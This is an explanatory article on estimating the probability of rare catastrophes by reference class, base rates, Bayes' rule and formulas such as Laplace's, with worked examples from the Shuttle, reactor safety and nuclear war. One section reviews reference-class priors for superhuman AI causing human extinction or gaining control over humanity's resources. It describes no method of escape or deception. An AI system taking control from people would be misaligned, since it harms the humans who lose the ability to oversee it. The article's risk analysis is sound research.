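# Estimating rare catastrophes by analogy and reference class

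## What is being estimated, and from what

Estimating a rare catastrophe means assigning a probability to a disaster that has seldom or never happened. Nuclear engineers have done this for reactor meltdowns, physicists for accidents at particle colliders, and researchers of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects) for nuclear war, pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI). Often they can rely on little except comparison. They may place the new case in a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and look up the base rate, the share of those cases in which the disaster occurred. Or they may argue by analogy from something better known, such as how ordinary machines break down. The resulting estimates help governments and researchers compare dangers and decide which deserve money and effort.

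Suppose an engineer wants to switch on a new kind of machine beside a city, and the mayor asks for the chance that it destroys the city in its first year. For a familiar danger, the engineer could divide the number of deaths by the number of people exposed. Motor vehicles killed 55,791 people in the United States in 1969, or about one person in 4,000, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). The same method fails for the new machine because, before anyone has run one, there have been zero disasters in zero trials, and zero divided by zero is undefined. If ten such machines then run for a year without incident, the division gives a probability of zero. That would mean the disaster cannot happen, but ten machine-years of operation are poor evidence for such a conclusion.

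Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who directed the reactor study, faced this problem. American commercial reactors had run for some 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without a melted core, so the risks his team worked with were "estimated, rather than measured". A clean record of that length is consistent with very different melt rates. The chance of seeing no melt in 200 reactor-years is about four in five if cores melt once in 1,000 reactor-years on average, and 99 in 100 if they melt once in 20,000.

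An estimate of a catastrophe's probability should name the period it covers. Martin Hellman, writing on nuclear deterrence in Scouras's *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, refuses to speak of "the probability of a nuclear war" without specifying a period. Even a 1% chance per year, if it stays the same, grows to about 63% over a century.

### Two meanings of probability

A probability can mean a long-run frequency or a degree of belief, and the mayor's question has an answer under only one of these meanings.

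The frequency interpretation treats a probability as a share of cases. The simplest version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, defines the probability of an attribute as the proportion of a finite reference class that actually has it. A coin that is never tossed then has no probability of landing heads, and a coin tossed once has a probability of either 0 or 1, even if it is evenly weighted. Richard von Mises, who developed a stricter theory based on infinite sequences, accepted that single cases have no probability, so the "probability of death" of one particular person had no meaning for him. Other frequentists define probability by what would happen if the trial were repeated forever. For the mayor, that means imagining an endless series of repetitions of the machine's first year, which nobody can observe.

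On the other reading, a probability is a person's degree of confidence. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet that pays one unit if the event happens. Someone who thinks one penny is a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if the machine destroys the city gives that outcome a probability of 1 in 10,000. A person's prices must follow the rules of probability, because a bettor whose prices break them will accept a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. But two people can both follow these rules while one gives the outcome a probability of 1 in 100 and the other 1 in a billion.

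Betting also works badly for the largest disasters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a man in Britain who bet that the world would end during the solar eclipse of August 1999. He stood to win a million pounds, but he probably could not have spent the money if he had won. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes a more recent example, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about human extinction by 2100. The question can never pay out, and the site asks its users to answer "in good faith". It is safer to treat the fair price as hypothetical.

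A probability statement about a one-off event can express a degree of belief, but it can express a frequency only if the speaker names a class of cases and talks about the class instead of the event. Frequencies still matter under the belief reading because they are evidence, and often the best available. Beard and colleagues report that the belief reading dominates work on existential risk, while frequencies are more common in public health. They add that people who state a degree of belief should give their reasons so that others can challenge those reasons. People disagree about whether a belief based on very little evidence should be given a number at all.

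### From fault to catastrophe

Disasters in engineered systems usually take several failures in a row. A *fault* is a single error or malfunction, whether or not it leads to harm. A *barrier* is anything that stops a fault from becoming a catastrophe, such as testing, monitoring or shutdown. A *near miss* is a fault that could have led to a catastrophe but didn't, because a barrier or luck stopped it. The *catastrophe* is the large-scale harm that these failures lead to.

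The Nuclear Regulatory Commission study traces one such chain through a water-cooled reactor. The fault is a break in a cooling pipe, which lets the high-pressure water escape as steam. The loss of water stops the nuclear chain reaction, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, at first at a few percent of the reactor's normal output, which is enough to melt it. The first barrier is the emergency cooling pumps. If they work, the core stays intact and the event is a near miss. If they fail, the fuel heats up to about 5,000 degrees Fahrenheit and melts. The radioactive material is still inside a nearly airtight containment building, where water sprays and filters trap much of it. The catastrophe happens only if a large amount escapes into the air and the wind carries it over people.

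Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and the chance of an accident that would kill 1,000 or more people soon afterwards at 1 in 100 million. By those figures, only one meltdown in 5,000 would kill that many people soon afterwards, and the most likely death toll from a meltdown was less than one. *The Reactor Safety Study*, a later history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, records that critics attacked Rasmussen's study so strongly that the commission disavowed the study's executive summary, where these figures appear.

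Because barriers stop most faults, there can be many near misses without a single catastrophe. No nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident, but Bennett, in another chapter of the volume on nuclear war, counts thirteen close calls of accidental or unauthorised detonation. Gordon Woo, a specialist in catastrophe risk whose work Beard and colleagues discuss, argues that estimators should use such cases. For example, if asteroids of a given size strike the Earth with a probability of 0.004 a year, a century will pass without a strike about two times in three. Someone who counts only strikes will then underestimate the danger, but would have more evidence if they also counted the asteroids of that size that flew close by.

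### Bayes' rule

A new piece of evidence, whether a near miss or another quiet year, should change a degree of belief by a definite amount. Bayes' rule gives the amount, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of one in five is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then a single multiplication:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

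The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before considering the evidence, and the posterior is its probability afterward. The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is under one hypothesis as under another.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Updating* (2022) gives the example of a test for a disease that five people in 1,000 have. The prior odds that a given person has the disease are 5 to 995, or 1 to 199. The test is positive for 99% of people with the disease and 2% of people without it, so the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 0.99 / 0.02, or about 50. Multiplying the prior odds by 50 gives posterior odds of about 1 to 4. A person who tests positive therefore has roughly a 20% chance of having the disease, even though the test is rarely wrong.

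The base rate matters even more when the condition is rarer. An older version of the same course, MIT's *Bayesian Updating* (2014), uses the example of Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder that it assumes affects one person in 15,000. A certain eye abnormality occurs in 70% of people with the syndrome and 7% of people without it, a likelihood ratio of 10. Someone with the abnormality still has only about a 1 in 1,500 chance of having the syndrome.

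The mayor might have two advisers who start from different priors. One puts the chance that the machine will destroy the city at 1 in 100, the other at 1 in a million. Both then learn something that is ten times as probable if the machine will destroy the city as if it won't. Their estimates rise to about 1 in 11 and 1 in 100,000, which are still far apart even though both advisers have reasoned correctly. Beard and colleagues point out that the choice of prior hardly matters in most sciences, because further evidence keeps arriving. Evidence about existential risk is sparse, so the prior matters a great deal.

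### Three sources of an estimate

The starting number can come from counts of past cases, a model of how the disaster would happen, or expert judgement. Scouras gives a similar list for nuclear war: historical case study, expert elicitation, and two ways of modelling a mechanism, probabilistic risk assessment and complex systems theory.

Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard and rated the methods behind them. The table below sorts most of those methods by source, with uses and ratings for rigour taken from the version of the survey in *An Anthology of Global Risk*. The ratings are the three researchers' informal opinion, and the uses are those they knew of in 2020.

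| Source | Method | What it needs | Applied to | Rigour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | Extrapolation and simple "toy" models | A record of events, and an assumption about their regularity | Volcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, space weather, particle physics, asteroids | Low |
| Mechanism | Fault trees | Close knowledge of the system; failure rates for its parts | Nuclear war, AI | Medium |
| Mechanism | Bayesian networks | A probability for every conditional link between parts | None | High/medium |
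| Mechanism | Adapted scientific models | An existing large model, and people who understand it well | Pandemics, climate, asteroids | High |
| Judgement | One person's opinion | An informed person | Existential risk overall, climate, asteroids, nuclear war | Low/medium |
| Judgement | Opinion surveys | Many respondents who judge independently | AI, nuclear war, existential risk overall | Medium |
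| Judgement | Structured elicitation | A panel, a facilitator, and time for training or discussion | Pandemics, nuclear war, existential risk overall | High/medium |

The simplest method is to count past events. If asteroids or eruptions of a given size arrive at a steady rate, the record gives the average interval between them and hence a yearly probability. If the record has no event of that size, an estimator can fit a curve to the smaller ones and extend it, as researchers have done for deaths from biological attacks, solar flares and influenza. The estimate then depends on the shape of the curve at sizes where there are no data to check it. Seth Baum writes in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, a reply to the survey, that the most severe catastrophes have never happened, so nobody can quantify their probability from past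 events alone.

A model of the mechanism estimates the missing total from the failure rates of the parts, and such an estimate is called a *probabilistic risk assessment*. Rasmussen's team used *event trees*, which start from a fault and follow what happens as each safety system works or fails, and *fault trees*, which start from a failure and work backwards to its possible causes. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of two failures if both must happen, and adds them if either is enough. If a control system fails in one year out of 100 and the emergency shutdown fails on one occasion in 1,000, the two together should fail about once in 100,000 years, provided the first failure does not make the second more likely. Bayesian networks, a more general kind of diagram, can represent such dependence, but the modeller must then supply a probability for every link.

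Estimating a catastrophe's probability from the steps that lead to it does not guarantee agreement. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk that research on modified influenza viruses would start a pandemic, and so did Ron Fouchier. Both estimates used the same simple model, in which a laboratory worker catches the virus and biosecurity measures then fail to contain it. Beard and colleagues note that the results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

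Expert judgement is popular because it needs no record and no diagram. About 45% of the sources in the survey relied on it at least in part, including every source on AI. Its quality depends heavily on how the questions are asked. When David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural outbreak that kills a billion people, they disputed that it could happen. He then asked them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, and had them think through what such a disease would have to be like. Afterwards only one still ruled it out, arguing that public health measures would always stop it. Structured methods build in similar pressure to reconsider. In the Delphi technique, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, panel members answer anonymously, read a summary of one another's reasons, and answer again.

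Weighting experts by their track record is harder for rare catastrophes, because no expert has a record of predicting them. People who forecast ordinary events well are a possible substitute, but the best performers in the Good Judgement Project, a large forecasting study, did markedly worse on questions about events more than twelve months away.

The survey also covers arguments that use almost no evidence about any particular hazard. The best known is the doomsday argument, an inference about how long humanity will last based on our position among all the humans who will ever live. The survey rates such arguments very low for rigour, though it allows that they may help someone choose a prior.

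In practice the sources overlap. Rasmussen's fault trees used data on failures of pumps, pipes and valves, and estimates of how often operators and maintenance crews make mistakes. Expert panels have usually seen the historical record. Even a simple count requires someone to judge which past cases are similar enough to include.

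## Choosing the reference class

To estimate a probability from a reference class, an estimator names the class, counts its members, and divides the number that ended in the outcome by the total to get the base rate. The estimator then adjusts the base rate for whatever is special about the new case. Psychologists call this method the *outside view*. An *inside view* is an estimate from the details of the case itself, such as its design and the plans of the people running it.

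The physicist Richard Feynman goes through these steps for a rocket in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. Feynman served on the commission that investigated why the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in 1986. Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift each Shuttle off the ground, and the commission wanted to know how likely such a booster was to fail. The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, used all previous flights of solid-fuel rockets as his reference class. Out of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, a base rate of about 1 in 25.

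Feynman then adjusted this figure because some of the failures happened on the first few flights of a new design, before engineers had found and fixed its errors. He thought 1 in 50 more reasonable for a mature rocket. Special care in choosing and inspecting parts might bring the rate below 1 in 100, though probably not to 1 in 1,000 with the technology of the time. The Shuttle had two boosters, so even at 1 in 100 per booster, a booster would fail on about 1 flight in 50.

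In this example, the adjustments cut the failure rate per rocket to a quarter of the base rate, and they are harder to check than the count, which anyone with the flight records can verify. Moving from 1 in 25 to 1 in 50 could also count as a change of class, from all solid-fuel rockets to mature ones. Adjusting a base rate and picking a narrower class are often two ways of making the same judgement.

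### The reference class problem

Every case belongs to many classes, and the base rate usually differs from one class to the next. The English logician John Venn discussed this difficulty in 1866, and philosophers now call it the *reference class problem*.

The mayor's machine also belongs to more than one reference class. Suppose that 1 in 100 machines of a new design exploded in their first year, but only 1 in 10,000 machines from this manufacturer did. Neither class contains the other. Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. New designs from this manufacturer would be a narrower class, but it has no past cases if the manufacturer has never built a new design before. Adding details makes a class more relevant but smaller, until it contains only the machine itself.

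Many philosophers consider the reference class problem fatal to the definition of probability as a frequency. Alan Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it also affects other interpretations. These include versions of the classical interpretation, which divides probability equally among the possible outcomes, and of the logical interpretation, which treats probability as the degree to which evidence supports a claim. They also include versions of the propensity interpretation, which treats probability as a physical tendency, and of the subjectivist interpretation, which treats it as a degree of belief and is the one most researchers of existential risk use.

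A subjectivist who only has to keep their betting prices consistent doesn't have to choose a reference class. But then nothing connects their probabilities to the world, and the mayor has no reason to act on them. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories because they don't explain clearly why probability should guide decisions. A subjectivist can also require degrees of belief to match known frequencies, but must then choose which reference class to take those frequencies from.

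Hájek separates a metaphysical question from an epistemological one. The metaphysical question is what *the* probability of an event is, given that each reference class yields a different one. He answers that probability always relates an outcome to a condition. An explosion has one probability given a new design and another given this manufacturer, and the two do not conflict. The epistemological question, which the mayor needs answered, is which of these probabilities to rely on when making a decision. Hájek concedes that this question remains.

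Insurers and hospitals avoid part of the problem because they make thousands of predictions. Suppose two statistical models both fit a hospital's records for every class anyone has checked, but for the same 1,000 patients, one model predicts an average readmission chance of 10% and the other predicts 40%. The hospital can treat those patients as a new class and count how many were readmitted. At least one model must be wrong about the average, and the hospital can use the count to correct it. If the hospital keeps doing this, it will end up with models that agree about most patients.

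The procedure does not establish the right number for any single patient, and it needs many cases with known outcomes. Two advisers who disagree about the mayor's machine have only one case, and they will not learn its outcome until the machine has run.

### The Space Shuttle

Feynman found that before the Challenger accident, working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

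NASA needed an estimate of the risk of booster failure partly because it planned to launch space probes powered by plutonium, which an accident could scatter. According to Harry Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, the first study found that solid-fuel boosters had failed on about 1 launch in 40. NASA set this record aside and used its own judgement to pick much lower figures, 1 in 1,000 and even 1 in 10,000. The Air Force objected to "the disregarding of that data" and to the lack of any quantitative justification for the new numbers. It estimated a rate of around 1 in 100 from the boosters' track record. NASA's Johnson Space Center then did its own analysis and put the probability of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000.

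A federal safety panel also disagreed with NASA. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed*, the panel's analysts used the record of 1,903 solid-fuel rocket launches to estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance of a booster failure. The panel had raised the discrepancy with NASA before the accident, and one member told Congress that "we couldn't stretch the historical data" to reach NASA's figure.

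All these people were counting solid-fuel rockets, but their figures ranged from 1 in 25 to 1 in 1,000, depending on which launches they included and how much credit they gave to improvements in design. That range was imprecise, but it gave them grounds to reject 1 in 100,000, which was a hundred times lower than their lowest figure.

NASA officials rejected the class partly because its rockets had carried no crew. They argued that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told Congress that the calculations ignored advances in rocket design and the extra safety margins of rockets built for people. He also said that NASA had tried similar estimates for the Apollo Moon missions of the 1960s and had discarded the study because the results were so pessimistic. Jones reports that one Apollo analysis put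 the chance of success at less than 5%. Apollo later landed astronauts on the Moon without losing a crew in space, so NASA's managers had some experience of a pessimistic estimate that turned out to be a poor prediction.

*Probabilistic Risk Analysis* (Bedford and Cooke, 2001) reports that a NASA task group formed in 1969 suggested safety goals for the Shuttle, including a chance of death or injury of no more than 1% per mission. NASA did not adopt these goals, saying that managers would treat such numbers as facts when they were subjective evaluations.

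Feynman replied that officials refused to judge reliability from historical experience, yet cited the historical success of crewed flights to defend their own confidence. He added that if engineering judgement was to replace the statistics, somebody had to explain why the engineers' judgement differed so much from the managers'. Silveira described the figure of 1 in 100,000 as a "design objective", a statement of how reliable a booster ought to be, so it may never have been an estimate in the ordinary sense.

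Two of the Shuttle's 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, ended in the loss of the vehicle and crew. If the true chance of a loss had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the probability of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million. At 1 in 100, it would have been about 39%.

The record of solid-fuel rockets covered only one of the two shuttle losses. A leaking booster joint destroyed Challenger, but Columbia was lost in 2003 because insulating foam had damaged the heat shield on its wing. Boosters therefore caused one loss in 135 flights, fewer than the two or three expected from Feynman's most favourable adjustment. With so few events, the difference could easily be chance, and NASA also redesigned the boosters after Challenger. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 covered every cause of loss and was close to the final record.

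A different reference class would have suggested a higher risk for the early flights. Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, explain that new launch vehicles have failed on their early flights much more often than probabilistic risk assessments predicted. The assessments usually describe a mature vehicle whose faults have largely been removed through testing and flight experience. Cross and Vesely therefore start from the launch records of earlier vehicles when they were new.

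NASA later reached a similar conclusion about the Shuttle. According to a press report quoted in Westgard QC's *Re-assessing Risk Assessment*, a NASA analysis put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16. Challenger was lost on the 25th Shuttle mission. By those figures, NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing the first 24 without a loss. The analysis may be too pessimistic, or NASA may have been lucky.

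Feynman also estimated the reliability of the Shuttle's liquid-fuel main engines from their running time. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds, and 13 of those failures came in the first half. Since engineers had probably solved many of the early problems, he guessed that at least one new kind of failure would appear in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine ran for about 500 seconds on a mission, so one failure in 250,000 seconds is 1 in 500 per engine per mission. He based his adjustment to the past failure rate on a visible trend in the data. People who relied more on their general knowledge of the engines disagreed widely about the chance of failure: the manufacturer's engineers said 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers 1 in 300, NASA's management 1 in 100,000, and an independent consultant 1 or 2 in 100.

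### Evidence for the outside view

The Shuttle is a single example, chosen because the accident made it famous. The more general case for the outside view comes from research on judgement and forecasting. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff's collection of reference classes for disasters caused by AI, cites two sources for it. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo wrote in a 1993 essay on the lessons of cognitive psychology for organisations that, given equal skill, "the outside view is much more likely to yield a realistic estimate". Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner observed in *Superforecasting* that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it.

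A likely reason is that people who plan a project think about the steps they can foresee, while the record of similar projects also includes the delays and breakdowns that nobody foresaw. A base rate can feel wrong to someone who knows a case well, because it leaves out most of what that person knows. Freitas-Groff thinks this feeling is a poor reason to ignore the base rate, since people also have it when the base rate turns out to be accurate.

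But researchers can show that one method beats another only by testing them on many questions with known outcomes, such as finished projects or political events that either happened or didn't by a certain date. Rare catastrophes don't happen often enough for anyone to score forecasts of them. Freitas-Groff argues that a method that works where people can observe the results is the best one to try where they can't. That is reasonable, but it is an extrapolation. The evidence supports starting from a base rate when a suitable class exists, but it provides much less guidance when every available class is a poor match.

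### Reference classes for extinction caused by AI

Freitas-Groff applied the method to superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all mental work better than people. Nobody has built such a system, so he looked for broader classes that would include its arrival. His prior for AGI causing human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined and interpreted those classes. He calls the work a rough, non-academic exercise and doesn't present the numbers as final.

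The table gives his averages for extinction over fifty years. Both averages in each row summarise several estimates he made for the same class.

| Class | What he used | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats | Estimates for asteroids, exploding stars, biological attacks and similar dangers | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |
| Newly capable species | Share of other species that died out after a more capable one arrived | 6.7% | 0.52% |
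| Threatening inventions | Past inventions that might have seemed able to cause extinction | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| AI systems to date | Deaths in a database of AI incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion | 0.072% | 0.14% |
| Product defects | Recalls and safety problems of cars, drugs and meat | 2.3% | 0.065% |
| All classes, weighted | | 3.8% | 0.032% |

**Newly capable species** get the most weight in Freitas-Groff's average. People who worry about AGI often compare humanity's future position with that of gorillas, whose survival now depends more on humans than on gorillas. If greater intelligence tends to bring control over others, the history of life should contain some evidence of it. Freitas-Groff starts with the large animals, such as mammoths, that humans encountered as they spread around the world. About 50% of these species died out shortly after humans arrived. If humans are the only member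 of the class, the base rate is 50%.

Other animals are intelligent too, however. There are eight species of great ape, including humans, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows the other seven have not driven anything to extinction. Dividing the human figure by eight gives 6.25% for an average great ape. Primates are also fairly intelligent, and dividing by their roughly 450 species instead gives 0.11%. All three calculations use the same extinctions, but the result changes by a factor of 450 depending on which animals count as "newly capable".

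He also includes mammals that people have introduced to islands. Each new mammal predator raised the chance that a given bird species would die out by about 0.6%, while plant-eating mammals had no measurable effect. Some details in this class may be more useful than the averages. Humans seem to have wiped out 62–80% of large animals in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia. Freitas-Groff sees this as a rough parallel to the worry that AI might become very capable very quickly.

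These extinctions happened over thousands of years, so converting them into a fifty-year risk requires another assumption. Freitas-Groff gives half the weight to the assumption that AGI would work at the pace of a biological species, which makes extinction within fifty years very unlikely. He gives the other half to the assumption that AGI could do as much computation in fifty years as humans did over the whole period of the extinctions. A more detailed version of his species calculation gives averages of 8.2% and 0.91%, somewhat higher than those in the table.

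**Known extinction threats** produce the lowest numbers. Humanity has never gone extinct, so there is no frequency to count, and this class instead collects estimates that other researchers made from physics or from the sizes of past disasters. The highest is for bioterrorism, at about 1 in 90,000 a year. Freitas-Groff gives this class the second-greatest weight, but he expects its figures to be too low for AGI, because an asteroid has no goals and it is hard to kill every human by accident. Someone could also argue that the figures are too high, because scientists have studied these dangers closely and the danger from AGI is more speculative.

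**Threatening inventions** are a more natural class, since AGI would be an invention. None of them has caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff uses a formula for classes with no recorded event. The result depends on the number of past cases, so the same history gives 5% if he groups similar inventions into nine kinds and 0.6% if he counts 81 inventions separately. He thinks the results are best read as upper limits because they leave out other evidence, such as humans having survived for hundreds of thousands of years.

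**AI systems to date** form a reference class that Freitas-Groff finds uninformative about extinction, though it might seem the closest match. The database contains at most a few dozen incidents in which AI systems killed people, and possibly fewer than ten on a stricter count. To estimate the chance of an incident that kills 8 billion people, he has to fit a curve to these small accidents and extend it far beyond them. A normal curve gives a probability of zero. A Pareto curve, which allows for rare and enormous events, gives up to about 1 in 10,000 a year. None of the curves passed a statistical test of fit.

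**Product defects** are well documented, but it isn't clear which ones to count. In the American records that Freitas-Groff used, 58.5% of car models had a recall within fifty years of production, and 8.2% had one for a fault that could kill. About 1.35% of new drugs left the market over safety problems. He puts the chance of dying from recalled meat at about 1 in 5 billion. A loose seat belt and a fatal design error are both defects, and the estimate for AGI depends on which is more like a defect that could end humanity. He ranks this class as the second-least informative, ahead only of existing AI systems.

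### Averaging the classes

Freitas-Groff combined the classes instead of picking one, and the way he combined them made a large difference. The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average, and the geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. For 10% and 0.001%, the arithmetic mean is about 5% and the geometric mean is 0.1%. The higher number almost entirely determines the arithmetic mean, while the geometric mean is halfway between the two on a scale where each step is a factor of ten.

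His weighted averages over fifty years are 3.8% by the arithmetic method and 0.032% by the geometric one, a difference of more than a hundred times. Over ten years they are 1.0% and 0.007%. (He takes the geometric means of odds, but for small probabilities this makes little difference.)

The right average depends on what the classes represent. If one of two classes is the correct guide, and each is equally likely to be that one, the rules of probability require the arithmetic mean. When one class gives 10% and the other practically nothing, this mean is about 5%, however tiny the second number is. If the two numbers are instead rough measurements of a single quantity, each as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the geometric mean makes more sense. Freitas-Groff reports both means and doesn't claim that either is correct.

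A single zero would make the whole geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces each zero with the smallest nonzero value in the set. Nine of the twelve annual estimates for existing AI systems are zero, so the replacements have a large effect. They make the geometric mean in that row of the table higher than the arithmetic mean, which is impossible when both are calculated from the same numbers.

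The results also depend on the outcome in question. Freitas-Groff separately estimated the share of humanity's resources that AGI might come to control. He used the share of land that humans now occupy, the share of wealth that companies and governments hold, and the share of work that AI could automate. These gave a prior of 5–60%, far above the figures for extinction. Existential risk includes permanent loss of human control as well as extinction, so he thinks the total lies between the two sets of numbers.

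### The dispute over rival classes

With so many classes available, people on each side of an argument can pick one that supports them. Someone who thinks AGI is dangerous can point to the extinction of the mammoths, and someone who disagrees can point to decades of frightening inventions that didn't kill everyone. Critics call this "reference class tennis", because each side answers the other's class with one of its own and both end up relying on the intuitions they started with.

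Freitas-Groff accepts that the problem is real but doesn't think it makes the method useless. He argues that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the spread of results gives an idea of the reasonable range. His range runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a factor of more than 1,600, which is too wide to settle many decisions. People who already disagree about AI will also disagree about which classes are plausible. He is more convincing when he says the exercise shows what someone must believe to reach a given number. In his results, a high estimate of extinction risk depends heavily on the effect of humans on other animals. A critic can then ask whether AGI would resemble humans in the relevant ways, which is a more specific question than whether it is dangerous.

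Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, had a different complaint. In a post, he called the outside view a "conversation-halter" because some people use it to end a discussion. They name a class and its base rate, then dismiss every detail of the case as the kind of inside-view reasoning that leads people astray. Because supporters of the method expect its results to feel wrong, they can treat any objection as a sign that it is working.

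Freitas-Groff replies that a reference class should be a starting point for discussion. He suggests taking the base rate as a prior and updating it on other arguments with Bayes' rule. Suppose someone judges an argument about AI to be ten times as probable if AGI will cause extinction as if it won't. Updating on it would raise his arithmetic average of 3.8% to about 28%, and the geometric average of 0.032% to about 0.3%. This answers Yudkowsky's complaint because it takes the details of the case into account, but the two estimates still differ by a factor of almost a hundred.

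Another approach is to model how the outcome comes about before choosing the class. An investor who wants to know whether a carmaker's share price will double could compare it with the share prices of other carmakers, those of technology firms, or its own price in earlier years. The possible classes are endless, and weighting them all would not help much. If the investor instead treats the price as a random walk, in which each day's change is unpredictable, they need records of how much such prices move. The model determines which feature is relevant, so the exact choice of companies matters less.

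The Shuttle engineers knew how solid-fuel rockets burned and how their joints and casings failed. Carrying a crew does not by itself make a joint stronger, so they had reason to include uncrewed rockets in the reference class and to ask NASA which design changes justified a lower failure rate. Researchers do not agree on how superhuman AI could cause human extinction. Those who expect an AI to compete with people for resources have reason to count the species that humans displaced, while those who expect an ordinary technical failure have reason to count product defects.

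## Estimating a rate when the catastrophe has never occurred

When ten machines have each run for a year without a disaster, dividing the number of disasters by the number of machine-years gives an estimated risk of zero. Statisticians use several formulas to avoid this result. They treat each machine-year as a trial and assume that the disaster has the same unknown probability, *p*, in every trial. They then estimate *p* using only *n*, the number of trials without a disaster.

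### Three formulas for a clean record

The oldest formula comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He asked how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. His prior made every value of *p* between 0 and 1 equally likely. If the disaster has probability *p* per trial, the chance of getting through *n* trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, so a clean record counts against high values of *p* much more than against low ones. Weighting each value of *p* by this chance and taking the average gives the probability of a disaster in the next trial (both integrals run from 0 to 1):

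**∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 / (n + 2)**

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) describes a simpler way to get the same result, which is to imagine two extra trials before the record began, one with a disaster and one without, and divide the total number of disasters by the total number of trials.

A second formula uses the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on values near 0 and near 1 because many kinds of events almost never happen or almost always do. This is equivalent to adding half a disaster and half a non-disaster to the record, which gives **0.5 / (n + 1)**.

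An estimator can also calculate an upper bound on *p* without choosing a prior. The bound is usually the value of *p* above which a clean record would have less than a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so **p ≈ 3 / n**. The result is an upper limit on *p*, not a best guess.

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in an attack since American aircraft bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. The table shows the formulas' results for those 81 years and for the mayor's ten machines.

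| Method | Formula | Ten machine-years | 81 years without a nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 1 / (n + 2) | 8.3% | 1.2% |
| Jeffreys | 0.5 / (n + 1) | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| 95% upper bound | about 3 / n | 26% | 3.7% |

(For ten trials the shortcut 3/n gives 30%, which is slightly too high, so the table shows the exact solution.)

The nuclear count starts just after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. One can argue for leaving them out because only one country had the bomb at the time, but including them would add an event to the record and raise the estimate.

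Laplace's formula extends to longer periods. The chance of no event in *m* more trials is (n + 1) / (n + m + 1), so the chance of at least one nuclear attack in the next century is 100/182, or about 55%. Compounding 1.2% a year for a century would give 70%. The lower figure is correct under Laplace's assumptions because *p* is uncertain but the same every year. Each further year without an attack would therefore lower the estimate of *p*, whereas compounding holds it at 1.2%.

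### What counts as a trial

Laplace's and Jeffreys' formulas give estimates that differ by a factor of two on the same record, only because their priors differ. Both priors also put the chance of a disaster at 50% before the first trial, which is a strange place to start. Someone who used Laplace's formula in August 1945 would have put the probability of another nuclear attack within ten years at 91%.

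That 91% also depends on how the person divides time into trials. With trials of two years it falls to 83%, and with trials of a month it rises to 99%. This choice matters less as the record gets longer. After 81 years, yearly and monthly trials both give about 1.2% for the coming year.

The choice of what to count matters more. Suppose nuclear war is only a danger during a crisis between nuclear powers, and that there have been ten serious crises since 1945 (an invented number). Laplace's formula then gives a risk of 1 in 12 for each crisis. Ten crises in 81 years is about one every eight years, so the average risk is about 1% a year, close to the earlier result. But the risk is about 15% in a year with two crises and almost zero in a year with none. Someone who counts only three of the crises as serious gets 1 in 5 per crisis.

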